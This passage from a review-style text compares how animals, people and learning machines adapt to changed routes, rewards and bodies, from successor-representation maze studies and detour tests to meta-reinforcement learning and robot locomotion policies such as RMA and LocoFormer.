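| Planning on a map | Room 2 (right) | Room 2 (right) |

The same agent therefore transfers to a new goal but fails when the path changes, as one would expect if adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than reaching a new goal.

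The rule by which the agent learns M explains the failure. Each time it moves from room *s* to room *s′*, it adjusts the row for *s*:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α[1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

Here 1ₛ counts the visit to *s*, and α is the learning rate. The row for room 1 doesn't change until the agent walks out of room 1 again. If α is 0.5, the first such walk after the doors have swapped lowers the value of room 1 from 8.1 to about 4.5, and the next lowers it to 2.6. The value keeps falling toward 0.81 without reaching it, while the outdated value of room 2 stays at exactly 0.81. An agent that always takes the entrance with the higher value would therefore keep using room 1 indefinitely. A single visit to room 2, by chance or out of curiosity, raises its value to about 4.5, and the agent then stops always choosing room 1.

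Transfer to new goals is limited too. The successor representation can handle a new goal only if the agent's old behaviour already led to it, because M describes where that behaviour leads. Suppose room 4 has another door, which the agent never used, to a room 7 that was always empty. If a reward of 20 is then put in room 7, room 2 becomes worth 16.2. But the agent's row for room 2 has a zero in the column for room 7, so its estimate of room 2's value doesn't change and it keeps choosing room 1.

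### People facing changed rewards and changed routes

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, had 58 people each play 20 short games based on the two-room problem. In each game, participants watched two three-picture sequences, one ending in a larger reward than the other, and rated which starting picture they preferred. Then they watched shortened sequences that began with the second picture. In eight games the rewards had swapped, in eight the final pictures had swapped, and in four nothing had changed. At the end of each game they rated the starting pictures again, without having seen them since the change.

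According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024), psychologists had traditionally taken success after a change in either rewards or routes as a sign of planning, because someone who relies on stored values would fail at both. A pure planner should adjust equally well to both changes, while someone who relies only on a successor representation should adjust to new rewards but not at all to new routes.

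People matched none of these exactly. They revised their preferences more after a change of rewards than after a change of routes, but still far more after a change of routes than after no change. They also took longer to answer after a change of routes. Momennejad and colleagues reproduced the results with a mixture of planning and a successor representation, in which planning partly corrects the outdated predictions. The longer response times fit this, since planning takes time and people need it most after a change of routes.

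In their second experiment, 88 people moved an avatar through the rooms of a castle and chose which way to go. The odds that a person switched to the better first room were about 2.2 times as high after the rewards changed as after the routes changed. The odds after the routes changed were still about ten times as high as when nothing had changed.

People might learn about new rewards faster than new doors. A planner that moves its estimates 90% of the way to each new reward it sees, but only 30% of the way to each new connection, would adapt to swapped rewards after one look. After seeing the swapped doors once, it would still give the old connections a probability of 0.7 and prefer room 1. It would produce the same uneven results without a successor representation.

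Momennejad and colleagues tested this with a third kind of change. They put a large new reward in a castle room that people had learned to pass by, like room 7 in the example. Only a reward had changed, so a planner that learns rewards quickly should have done well, but people switched about as rarely as after a change of routes, with no statistically detectable difference. This supports the successor representation, which fails in both cases for the same reason. Researchers still consider the alternative. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026), which gave a similar task to 130 low-risk drinkers, simulated a planner with these two learning rates alongside several kinds of successor representation.

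An agent could also correct its stored predictions by mentally replaying recent experience while it rests. In the two-room maze, after the agent learns that room 3 now leads to room 6, replaying the step from room 1 to room 3 would correct its predictions for room 1. Momennejad and colleagues mention replay as another possible source of people's partial success, but their experiments don't distinguish it from planning at the moment of choice.

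### Tolman's rats

The psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik gave rats a similar problem in 1930. Their maze had a short, straight path to the food and two detours. The shorter detour rejoined the straight path before its last stretch, and the longer one rejoined it just before the food. A block early on the straight path left both detours open, so a rat did best to take the shorter one. A block on the last stretch left only the longer detour open.

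On the test day, rats that had learned the maze and practised with the early block went down the straight path and found its last stretch blocked. After turning back, they mostly took the longer detour without trying the shorter one. Rats relying on stored action values would have taken the shorter detour, which had always been the better alternative. The same would be true with a successor representation, because the rats' predictions for the shorter detour could change only after they had walked it again. To reject the shorter detour untried, a rat has to know that this detour shares the blocked stretch with the straight path.

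*Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* reproduced this behaviour in 40 simulated animals. The simulated animals learned the layout in 12 runs on the first day, with all the paths open, and then had 156 runs over the next 13 days with a block in place. The model plans on a learned map of the maze, so it shows that planning is enough to explain the rats' choices, though not that the rats planned. Later experiments with real rats were less favourable, as the rats often needed several exposures to a set of paths before they moved to the best shortcut, and sometimes failed to pick the best of several new paths.

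### Rats and people in a maze with shifting barriers

De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, compared the three ways of choosing a route over many more changes. Nine rats ran on a platform two metres square, made of 100 removable tiles. One tile, always in the same place relative to a black curtain, gave chocolate milk to a rat that waited on it for five seconds. Eighteen people searched for a hidden gold star, worth money, in a virtual maze of the same proportions, where fog on the floor hid missing tiles until a person stood next to them.

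Rats and people first learned to find the goal with every tile in place. The experimenters then removed tiles, leaving gaps that blocked the direct path. Each rat and person faced the same 25 layouts, with ten 45-second trials on each. The goal never moved, so the maze tested robustness to changed paths rather than transfer to new goals. Each change was made before a trial began, but people navigating in the fog came upon it along the way, much like a runtime obstacle.

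Rats and people both improved over the ten trials on each maze layout. People reached the goal more often overall and took more direct routes, though the rats did better on three of the layouts. The two species also tended to visit the same parts of the maze, with a correlation of 0.67. Both sometimes took nearly the shortest route on their first attempt at a new layout.

To compare rats and people with machines, de Cothi and colleagues wrote an agent of each type. The agent with stored action values learned by trial and error. The planner kept a grid of which tiles were present, corrected it as it passed next to them, and searched it for the shortest route. The third agent learned a successor representation. De Cothi and colleagues made each agent follow the path that a particular rat or person had taken, and calculated how probable each move was given the agent's own values.

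The successor representation best explained 70% of the people's trials and 60% of the rats'. Its total advantage over planning, in natural log units of probability, was 538 for people and 225 for rats. Averaged over the 4,500 trials that 18 people would complete, this makes a typical recorded path only about 13% more probable under the successor representation than under planning. For rats, the figure is about 11%. The margin over stored action values was larger, at about 53% for people and 45% for rats. The ranking is unlikely to be an accident because it was consistent across individuals and throughout the ten trials. However, the thin margin over planning does not rule out that people and rats also planned.

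After training each agent on the earlier paths of a particular rat or person, they ran the agents in the maze. The planner reached the goal most often, and the agent with stored action values least often. When a gap blocked its usual route, the agent with stored action values stayed in the same area and often failed if the detour led away from the goal. It got worse over the ten trials because the later starting positions required more roundabout routes.

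The successor agent at first made similar mistakes, but learned to avoid dead ends after a few trials. It could recover here, unlike in the two-room example, because every trial took it along the whole route and updated its predictions. The planner's weakness was its outdated map. After a change, it had no stored values to fall back on and had to explore widely before its searches were useful again. The planner still did better than people on the first five trials of a layout. By the last five trials, people did as well as the planner, but rats still did worse.

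The agents struggled most with layouts whose best route conflicted with the previous layout's best route, and did well when the two routes were similar. People and the successor agent had difficulty with much the same layouts. The rats' difficulties matched those of the successor agent and the planner about equally well. An agent that stores predictions is thus more robust to a change when more of the old route still works.

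People's routes were closer to the planner's on the first five trials of a new layout and closer to the successor agent's on the last five. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that people plan when a layout is new, then switch to stored knowledge, which takes less computation, once it works well enough. But the starting positions also became more complicated from trial to trial, so people may have stopped planning because the routes had become too long to work out, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

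The comparison was also limited because it included only three agents, none of which combined planning with stored predictions, as the best-fitting model of Momennejad and colleagues did. The agents always had their exact location, while rats and people had to work out theirs from the curtain. Rats spent more time along the edges, perhaps because edges feel safer to them, whereas all the agents were designed to treat the shortest route as the best. Recordings from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, suggest that rats may use both stored and updated maps. When doorways closed in a four-room maze, the activity that marks a rat's position changed little, but the brief bursts in which the hippocampus replays routes followed the new layout, which is consistent with rehearsal correcting outdated predictions.

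### Whether one detour prepares an animal for another

An animal that gets round obstacles in one maze may still fail at other obstacles. In the classic detour test, an animal can see food behind a barrier and has to move away from the food to reach it. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) reviewed these tests, which had by then been used in at least 127 studies and on 96 species. In every version, the direct path is blocked and a roundabout one is open. If animals understood this principle, those that did well on one version should do well on the others.

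The evidence that skill at getting round one barrier carries over to others is weak. Dogs' and wolves' scores on a test in which they walked round a barrier were uncorrelated with their scores on an equivalent test in which they reached round it. Children found it harder to walk round a transparent barrier than to reach round one. Dogs and goats got past the same V-shaped fence more easily when they started inside the V than when they started outside it. Chicks did better with horizontal bars than with vertical ones, while young herring gulls did better with vertical bars. Kabadayi and colleagues suggest that vertical obstacles may matter more to birds that fly well.

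These results could mean that each species learns particular movements around particular barriers. They could also mean that the tests measure different abilities. An animal at a fence has to work out a way round and resist running straight at the food.

Many species, including cats, dogs, mice and human infants, get round an opaque barrier more easily than an otherwise identical transparent one. The route is the same, so the difficulty probably comes from seeing the food. Food close behind the barrier is also harder to turn away from than food farther off. Kabadayi and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between knowing and acting, in which the animal knows the way round but runs into the barrier anyway.

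Some animals may bump into a transparent barrier because they don't know that it is solid. Juszczak and Miller (2016), in *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers*, put mice in a tank of shallow water with a platform to climb onto. A V-shaped barrier in front of the platform was clear for one group, striped for another and white for a third. The clear barrier was the hardest, because the mice could see through it but not swim through it. About two weeks later, the researchers retrained each group on its own barrier and then tested all the mice on the clear one. Performance depended on the ability to resist swimming straight at the platform and on earlier experience with barriers.

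Juszczak and Miller also moved the platform to the other side of the barrier, so the mice had to detour in the opposite direction. Every mouse had a favourite side, and most chose it by turning the same way relative to their own bodies, not by heading for the same side of the room. A mouse like this can look as if it has transferred its skill to a new arrangement when it is mostly repeating a turn.

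A study of marmosets most clearly separates the ability to hold back a direct reach from the ability to transfer a learned solution. The monkeys had to reach around the side of a transparent box. Those with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain just above the eyes, did poorly but overcame this after long training with an opaque box of the same shape. Those with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the front of the brain, could learn the movement with the opaque box but had trouble using it on the transparent one. Kabadayi and colleagues conclude that at least two brain areas help with transparent barriers, one that restrains the direct reach and one that transfers the solution between boxes. An animal could therefore fail the test because it can't restrain the reach or because it can't transfer the solution, and a low score alone wouldn't show which.

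Repeating the transparent cylinder test changes what it measures. Song sparrows and parrots reach perfect scores after repeated trials, whereas practice tends to help little on other tests of restraint. An animal that has learned to go to the open end no longer has to restrain itself. The parrots' poor early scores, compared with those of ravens and great apes, may therefore be weak evidence of how parrots would do at other obstacles.

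### Tests of planning

Detour tests can also reduce the food's attraction by hiding it along the way. The animal sees the food at the start, then has to choose, without seeing it, between routes, only some of which lead there. Octopuses choosing between two openings were correct in about three of four trials. Jumping spiders that could see prey on top of a pole, but could reach it only by walking where they could not see it, were often highly successful.

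Success at a test that seems to require planning can come from a simpler process. In one such test, a chick in a box sees food, then turns round and chooses among four compartments, two of which lead to the food. Robots built to repeat this experiment had no stored map and no memory of where the goal lay. They relied on exploration, feedback from their sensors and the shape of the box, and 22 of 24 chose a correct compartment. Chicks may work differently, but passing this test doesn't prove that they plan.

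Kabadayi and colleagues recommend watching what animals do at the point of choice. Rats at an unfamiliar junction sometimes pause and look back and forth while cells in the hippocampus fire in sequences that represent the possible paths ahead. This mostly happens when the problem is new and fades with repetition, so averaging many trials may hide it. Similarly, people's routes look most like planning when a layout is new.

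### When an old solution gets in the way

Practising one detour can make the next change harder to handle. More than a century ago, Edward Thorndike found that chickens that had taken a detour 75 to 80 times tended to ignore a shortcut when he opened one. Dogs also keep to a practised detour when a shorter way is available. Dogs and squirrel monkeys used to a gap in a barrier also did worse at going round the barrier after the gap had closed, whereas dingoes went round as efficiently as before. All these animals knew how to get to the food, but some were slow to give up a route that had worked.

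Raoult, Osthaus and colleagues (2021), in *Goats show higher behavioural flexibility than sheep in a spatial detour task*, tested 21 goats and 28 sheep. Each animal crossed a pen to reach a familiar person with food, passing through a gap at one end of a straight barrier. After one to four trials, the experimenters moved the gap to the other end, in plain view, and ran four more. A trial counted as correct if the animal headed for the new gap without straying into the other half of the pen.

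| Trial after the gap moved | Correct goats (of 21) | Correct sheep (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 (43%) | 5 (18%) |
| 2 | 16 (76%) | 12 (43%) |
| 3 | 20 (95%) | 19 (68%) |
| 4 | 21 (100%) | 24 (86%) |

Goats did better than chance from the second trial after the gap moved, and sheep only in the fourth. Animals that had used the old gap once were about equally likely to go to either side, while those with two or more trials tended to go to the old one. Planning explains little of this, because the new gap was in full view and any animal could have walked straight to it.

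Raoult and colleagues link the difference to diet. Goats browse on shrubs and leaves that grow in scattered patches, so they may benefit from switching, while sheep graze on grass that is spread more evenly. Goats and sheep have similar social lives and histories of domestication, which makes the comparison more informative than most. But the sheep were less accurate even before the gap moved. On the first trial, 17 of 28 sheep went straight to it, compared with all 21 goats. The goats were also between 3 and 17 years old and of both sexes, while the sheep were all females a few months old, and the two groups had different food and walked on different ground. Age or general accuracy could explain some of the difference between the species.

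Both goats and sheep can hold back from reaching straight for the food in the transparent cylinder test, so the sheep's slower adjustment to the moved gap doesn't seem to come from a general lack of restraint. Here too, success at one detour test does not guarantee success at another.

Dogs rely more than cats on what worked last time. Shajid Pyari, Vékony and colleagues (2022), in *Companion Cats Show No Effect of Trial-and-Error Learning Compared to Dogs*, placed food in the inner corner of a V-shaped mesh fence and gave 53 cats and 38 small dogs three one-minute trials each. The dogs reached the food faster than the cats, got quicker from trial to trial, and kept to the side where they had succeeded. The cats did not get quicker and chose a side regardless of where they had succeeded before. Moving a laser dot round the fence as a demonstration didn't affect the speed or direction of either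 species.

Shajid Pyari and colleagues suggest that going round a transparent fence is harder for dogs than for cats, so dogs depend more on earlier success. The setting may also have mattered, since the cats did the test at home and the dogs in a laboratory. The dogs' habit of repeating a successful route does no harm while the fence stays the same, and it probably saves time. If one side had closed, the habit might have slowed the dogs down, as it did those that ignored shortcuts, while cats that already alternated between sides would have had less to unlearn. But the experimenters left both sides open throughout, so it is unclear whether the cats would have coped better with a closed side.

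## Learning to adapt from varied practice

Dogs that practised at one fence got quicker at one route round it. A learner that practises with many arrangements might learn the more general skill of finding out which arrangement it is facing. That skill could help with both new tasks and disturbances. A robot arm that has opened many kinds of drawer could tell from the first tug whether the next one slides, tilts or sticks, both when the drawer is in a new kitchen and when a familiar drawer has just jammed. Psychologists call the general effect learning to learn. *Learning to learn* (Thomas, 2019) defines it as the observation that earlier learning often makes later learning easier.

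### Practice in monkeys and people

The psychologist Harry Harlow published the first experiment designed to study this kind of transfer in monkeys in 1949. As Medin (1972) describes it, the monkeys worked through 344 problems. In each one they chose repeatedly between two objects, one of which always earned a reward. Every problem used a new pair, so the first choice was a guess that served only to show them which object earned the reward. Harlow measured learning by how fast the monkeys improved after that choice. They improved gradually on the early problems, but after practice with many pairs they learned new ones much faster.

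The monkeys could learn to keep choosing the same object if it brought a reward on the first trial, and to switch if it didn't. They could apply this rule to each new pair, even though nothing they knew about earlier objects could help. An animal that follows the rule is right half the time on the first trial and every time afterwards. Each new pair is a new task, so the monkeys' improvement counts as task transfer, although all the tasks had the same form.

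Varied practice did not have this effect at every age. *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning, delayed response* (Harlow, Harlow and colleagues, 1960) compared groups of infants aged from 60 to 360 days. The ability to learn a first problem improved until about 150 days and then levelled off. But no group matched adults at learning faster from one problem to the next, and the youngest infants hardly sped up at all. Learning from a series of problems evidently requires more than learning a single one, perhaps a better memory.

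In *Motor Task Variation Induces Structural Learning* (2009), Braun, Aertsen and colleagues tested people's robustness to changed conditions in a similar way. People reached for targets in virtual reality while a computer rotated the displayed position of their hand, so that a reach straight ahead might appear to veer left. One group made 800 reaches. The rotation changed to a random angle between −90° and +90° after every eight reaches, one to each of eight targets. A control group made similar reaches without rotation. Then both groups faced a fixed rotation of +60°.

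The random rotations averaged about zero, so learning only their average would not have helped. Yet over the first ten reaches of the test, the group with varied practice moved faster than the control group and made smaller errors, both in the initial direction and over the whole path. Recent practice at a similar angle can't explain this, because the last rotations before the test averaged −12°, which is in the wrong direction.

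To check whether the group had simply remembered the rotations near 60° that it had met, Braun and colleagues gave a third group just as many rotations of about that size, but filled the rest of its practice with random mixtures of rotating, stretching and skewing. This third group did worse in the test than the rotation-only group, and its initial aim improved even more slowly than the control group's.

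A rotation has one unknown, its angle, so someone who knows that the distortion is a rotation can correct all eight reaching directions after one miss. A mixture of rotation, stretching and skewing has four unknowns, and each reach gives only two numbers, so one miss leaves the other directions uncertain. Braun and colleagues use the term structural learning for discovering the form that a set of distortions shares.

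Adapting to one rotation usually makes the opposite one harder to learn. When the rotation switched to −60°, the control group showed this interference, but it was much weaker in the group that had practised random rotations. Varied practice had reduced the sort of rigidity seen in animals that kept using a single practised detour.

Knowing the form that earlier tasks shared can also cause errors when a new task has a different form. In another of their experiments, people practised reaching in three dimensions with random rotations that were either all horizontal or all vertical. Each group adapted faster to new rotations of the kind it had practised. But when the horizontal group faced a vertical rotation, some of its corrections were horizontal and so did not help.

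Bond and Taylor (2017), in *Structural Learning in a Visuomotor Adaptation Task Is Explicitly Accessible*, also found faster learning after varied rotations. The benefit came from deliberate re-aiming, such as deciding to aim well to the right of the target, with little or no contribution from unconscious adjustment. This fits the idea that varied practice teaches people to work out what situation they are in. It may also limit how much the skill helps with sudden disturbances, such as slipping on ice, which leave little time to decide how to respond.

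*Structure learning in action*, a review of this research, describes an experiment in which people walked on a treadmill or practised balancing while wearing either one pair of distorting lenses or a variety of them. They then took a walking test in which they had to avoid obstacles. Those who had walked with a variety of lenses learned the new task more easily, but balancing practice, which was unlike the test, brought no benefit even with varied lenses.

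### How a machine learns to adapt

The machine version of this training is called meta-reinforcement learning. A program draws an environment at random, such as a simulated kitchen with a certain kind of drawer, without identifying it to the policy. The policy then makes several attempts, called trials, in that environment. Between trials, the simulator returns everything to its starting position but keeps the policy's memory. The series of trials is called an episode. After each episode, the program clears the memory and draws another environment.

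During training, the program adjusts the policy's weights to increase the total reward over the episode:

J(θ) = average over environments of [ R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ ]

Here θ are the weights, Rᵢ is the reward from trial *i*, and *k* is the number of trials. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the policy adapts only through what it stores in memory.

This objective makes testing the environment worthwhile, although it does not reward exploration directly. Suppose that a hard pull opens any drawer 60% of the time, while a light sideways push always opens half of the drawers and never opens the others. An arm with one attempt should pull, because a push has only a 50% chance of working. An arm with five attempts and no memory should also pull every time, for an average of 3 successes. With five attempts and a memory, the arm can push first. If the drawer opens, it keeps pushing and succeeds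 five times. If not, it pulls for the other four attempts and succeeds 2.4 times on average. This gives an overall average of 3.7 successes, so training will favour pushing first.

An arm without memory has to find one way of acting that works tolerably well everywhere. Domain randomisation, which means training in many simulated variants of an environment with randomly varied physics or appearance, tends to produce this kind of behaviour when the policy can't tell the variants apart. Memory lets the arm choose the best action for the drawer in front of it. Memory plays roughly the same role as the belief about shifts in Ceriscioli and Mohan's theory, but the designers don't have to supply a causal model or a list of shifts.

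The same memory can help when an obstacle appears during a task. If a drawer that has opened four times suddenly resists, the mismatch is a sign that something has changed. However, training encourages a policy to detect such changes only if they sometimes occur within an episode. If every practice drawer behaved the same way throughout an episode, the policy could learn to identify each drawer's behavior once and ignore later evidence.

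### Walking on changing ground

Domain randomisation can make a robot more robust even without such a memory. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) compares simulated four-legged robots that learned to walk with healthy motors and with degraded ones. Four network designs trained on healthy motors had survival rates between 0.57 and 0.70 on degraded motors. When trained on degraded motors and tested on healthy ones, all four had a survival rate of 1.00. Building the structure of the robot's body into the network did not eliminate this gap. However, the policies trained on degraded motors followed the commanded speed rather loosely, with errors of about 0.31 even on healthy motors, which may reflect a cautious gait.

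Rapid motor adaptation (RMA) added a way to tell conditions apart. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained the four-legged robot A1 in two stages, both in simulation. In the first, a small network compressed 17 numbers describing the conditions into eight. The 17 included the load, the strength of each motor and the friction of the ground. The policy used the eight compressed numbers, together with the positions and speeds of the joints, to choose its next movement.

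A real robot has no such description, so the second stage trained another network to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of movement. This works because a leg rarely moves exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the conditions. On a slippery floor, for example, a foot slides too far. The network learned from walks guided by its own estimates, which were poor at first, so its training data included a lot of stumbling.

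Kumar, Fu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation under conditions slightly more extreme than those in training. The conditions also changed during the walk, about once a second on average.

| Policy | Success rate (%) | Distance covered (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation only | 62.4 | 1.13 |
| Estimates the physical quantities themselves | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| Rapid motor adaptation, with the estimate switched off | 52.1 | 1.15 |
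| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5 | 1.34 |
| Receives the true conditions | 76.2 | 1.35 |

All these policies were trained under varied conditions. The policy given the true conditions scored 13.8 points higher than domain randomisation alone, and the one using the half-second estimate scored 11.1 points higher. The policy that directly estimated friction, load and the other conditions did worse than domain randomisation. Kumar, Fu and colleagues conclude that such estimates are difficult and unnecessary, since the robot only needs to know how its movement should change.

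The real A1 robot crossed an oily patch with its feet wrapped in plastic in 90% of runs. In one of these runs, it began to slip after about two seconds, and two of the eight estimated numbers changed. It then recovered roughly its earlier rhythm, while the estimates stayed at their new values, which was correct because the floor was still slippery. The robot also carried loads of up to 12 kg, its own weight. With the estimate switched off and more than 8 kg on its back, it rarely fell but didn't move forward.

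The robot walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although its training had included no stairs. It failed mostly because of larger disturbances, such as a sudden drop on the stairs or rocks blocking several legs. It had no cameras and could detect obstacles only by touch, whereas some later robots combine vision and touch. These trials tested robustness rather than transfer to new tasks, because the robot's only task was to walk forward.

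### The adaptive agent

DeepMind applied the same principle to new tasks. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), its Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world, where it saw only what was in front of it. Each task combined a layout, a goal and a set of rules, some of them hidden. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with new objects when the two came close together. The agent had to experiment to find out which objects to combine, and a wrong combination could make the goal unreachable until the next trial.

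A training episode had one to six trials, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The team drew tasks from a pool of 25 billion, and a program selected those near the limit of the agent's ability, since most random tasks would have been too easy or too hard to teach it anything. The agent's memory used attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh the relevance of particular past moments to the present.

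The team tested the agent on 1,000 tasks outside the training set and scored it against a version fine-tuned on those tasks. The agent did better on over 80% of the tasks when given more trials. It kept improving with up to 13 trials, more than any training episode had contained. On the first trial it did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not worsened its first attempts.

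On 30 further tasks designed by hand, the agent improved over successive trials about as quickly as human players, although the players reported a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores. The agent typically tried various combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated it more efficiently. It failed some tasks, including one that people solved by using an object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in training.

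Varied practice alone was not enough. An agent with a plain recurrent network, which compresses its whole past into a summary of fixed size, did not adapt in this world. Adding attention to it recovered most of the difference. Larger networks and longer memories helped more when the agent had more trials. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks also did better than equally large agents trained on 200 million.

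These are tests of few-shot transfer in which, unusually, the agent learned from its own attempts without fine-tuning. They don't measure how it would respond to a runtime obstacle, because a task's rules stayed the same throughout an episode.

### LocoFormer

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) varied the walking robots themselves. They generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, with and without wheels, and randomised their joint arrangement, mass and centre of mass, among other things. None copied the exact specifications of a commercial robot. The policy received no description of the body it was controlling and had to infer the body's properties from how it moved.

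During training, a robot could fall and restart any number of times within a random time limit, after which it had a final trial. The policy kept its memory across falls and maximised total reward over the whole episode, with later rewards counting for less. Each layer of the network could attend to the current stretch of movement and to stored results from the previous one. With six layers, information could reach the present from up to 896 time steps earlier, or about 18 seconds, compared with half a second in rapid motor adaptation.

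The policy was tested on simulations of ten commercial and research robots that it had never controlled. Each robot had to move towards a random goal over rough ground in 1,000 different environments. The score was the average progress towards the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Five two-legged robots | Three four-legged robots | Two wheeled robots | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, first attempt | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
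| LocoFormer, after five seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent network, same training | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Short memory, given the body's specifications | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Specialist trained on each robot | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

LocoFormer performed nearly as well as specialists trained on the test robot itself. Five seconds of practice helped most with TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, raising its score from 0.87 to 0.96. In simulation, TRON1 fell in early trials, then gradually learned to stay upright.

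Liu and colleagues also examined the network's internal signals while it controlled four different humanoid robots. The signals were much the same for all four during the first second, but had formed separate clusters by five seconds. This is what one would expect if the policy was identifying which body it was controlling, though it doesn't prove that the policy used those signals to control movement.

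Researchers locked one knee of a real four-legged Go2 robot while LocoFormer was controlling its walk. No robot in training had walked on three legs. The Go2 tipped forward at first, then shifted its weight back onto its other three legs and was walking again after two or three seconds. Some other robots respond to damage by switching among gaits stored in advance, but LocoFormer had none stored. When a wheeled robot's wheels stopped responding, it began to walk, and when they worked again, it went back to rolling.

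Robots took longer to adapt to larger changes. After Liu and colleagues cut off the robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it began moving forward with large swings of its thighs. When a robot had to balance on two legs without ankle motors, it fell in the first trial and walked stably in the third. Liu and colleagues do not report the number of attempts or success rates for these demonstrations, so it is unclear how often they would work.

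These are all tests of robustness by the definitions used earlier for robot arms, because the task was always to move while the body, the ground or the motors changed. Jaquier and colleagues would count control of a new body as transfer between robots. LocoFormer therefore shows that one policy can handle both a new body and an injury to a familiar one, which is a good part of what the theory of learning to adapt predicts. It doesn't show that such a policy could take on new goals.

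### What the comparisons separate

The recurrent network trained on the same 100,000 robots with the same objective as LocoFormer, but scored 0.37. Variety and a reward summed over trials were therefore not enough, which agrees with the adaptive agent's results. A fixed-size summary may make it hard to retain the few moments that reveal what the body is like, while attention can go back to them. The recurrent network may also have been harder to train in this setting. It did far better with wheeled robots than with two-legged ones, which leave little time to learn before they fall.

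The short-memory policy's result is harder to interpret because the policy differed from LocoFormer in two ways. It knew the body's specifications, and it could look back over only 64 time steps, a little more than a second at LocoFormer's usual rate. Its average score of 0.78 was also pulled down by one robot, TRON1, on which it scored 0.07. Without TRON1 its average would be 0.86, against 0.97 for LocoFormer. The two scored almost equally on four-legged robots, so for those robots accurate specifications were nearly as good as a long memory.

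Other comparisons would better separate the effects of memory and variety. Testing a policy with a short memory and no specifications would show what the extra seconds of memory contribute, and testing a policy with a long memory that had trained on only one robot would show what the variety contributes. The specialists come closest, but Liu and colleagues tested each only on its own robot. They report that under twice the range of random variation used in training, robots stayed upright longer the more time they had to adapt. This supports the role of memory, since the weights didn't change.

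Training also took about 500 times as much computation as training one specialist, although this is little per robot when divided among 100,000. The method depends on people designing a space of simulated bodies broad enough to prepare the policy for real ones.

### Commercial interest and independent evidence

The three LocoFormer researchers all worked at Skild AI, which has an interest in the conclusion. Pathak is its chief executive. In January 2026 Skild AI announced that it had raised close to $1.4 billion at a valuation of more than $14 billion, and described a general "brain" that can control any robot without knowing its exact form. The company says this software can adapt to lost limbs and jammed wheels, load a dishwasher and cook an egg. The LocoFormer experiments are relevant to the claim about adaptation but not to the one about household tasks. *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot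 brain on Blackwell assembly lines*, a March 2026 report in The Indian Express, describes an early commercial use of the company's model by robots on Foxconn's assembly lines in Houston.

As far as published work shows, researchers elsewhere have not repeated the test on ten unseen robots. The closest outside check is *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, by Li, Ai and colleagues (2026). They trained one network to estimate how far each joint could move and how heavy the robot's trunk was, and another to walk using those estimates. In simulation, this did better than a policy that turned recent history straight into movement, which they regard as LocoFormer's approach. But they built that policy themselves for a single type of robot and gave it only a short window of history, so its weaker results are little evidence about LocoFormer's long memory or its training on many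 bodies.

They then tried the method on a real Go2 robot, running ten trials per condition with the change in place from the start.

| Change to the robot | Success without adaptation | Success with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Front right leg limited to 30% of its normal range | 20% | 80% |
| Front right leg limited to 10% of its normal range | 0% | 30% |
| Load of 2.5 kg | 30% | 70% |
| Load of 5 kg | 0% | 50% |

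Adaptation helped in every condition, but the robot still failed in most trials with the leg almost locked. The changes were also within the range it had practised in simulation, unlike the locked knee in LocoFormer. When Li, Ai and colleagues made the same kinds of change while the robot was walking, its estimates settled within about 0.4 seconds and its gait adapted, though they describe only representative trials. Estimating the physical quantities directly worked well in simulation for these two kinds of change, but it did not work well for Kumar, Fu and colleagues. Joint range and trunk weight may be easier to identify from a few steps than a combination of friction, load and the strength of twelve motors.

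*PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that recurrent networks are the problem. Its policy for two-, three- and four-legged robots combines a small recurrent network with a description of the body taken from the robot's design file. The policy controlled two real four-legged robots, which also walked on three legs and on two. Training took 2.7 days on one graphics processor.

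They found that training on varied robots can cause problems, because robots with more joints collect larger penalties and easy robots can crowd out hard ones. They therefore divided these reward terms by the number of joints or legs and gave more practice to the robots that were doing badly. Without the division, the average return fell from 5.0 to 1.1. The recurrent network in the LocoFormer comparison may have suffered from similar imbalances, although it also had the harder job of inferring the robot's body without a design file. Such a file, however, wouldn't show that a knee had just locked.

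Further training is the main alternative to adapting through memory. *SHOES* (2026) reports that when a walking robot had to wear shoes, its performance dropped to 67.0% of its barefoot level. After 30,000 steps of practice, which trained small additional modules around the frozen original policy, it recovered to 93.5%. This works well for a lasting change such as new shoes, but it is too slow to help a robot whose knee locks in mid-stride.

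The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) applies learning from recent experience to robot arms. Its policy chooses each movement partly from a record of what it has seen and done earlier in the episode, while its weights stay fixed. Because arms do a wider variety of tasks than walking robots, they would allow a more direct test of whether the same skill helps with both new tasks and unexpected obstacles. An experimenter could run the policy with and without this record, both on a dishwasher it has never loaded and on a familiar shelf where a cereal box slides into the way.

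## Keeping several ways to do the same thing

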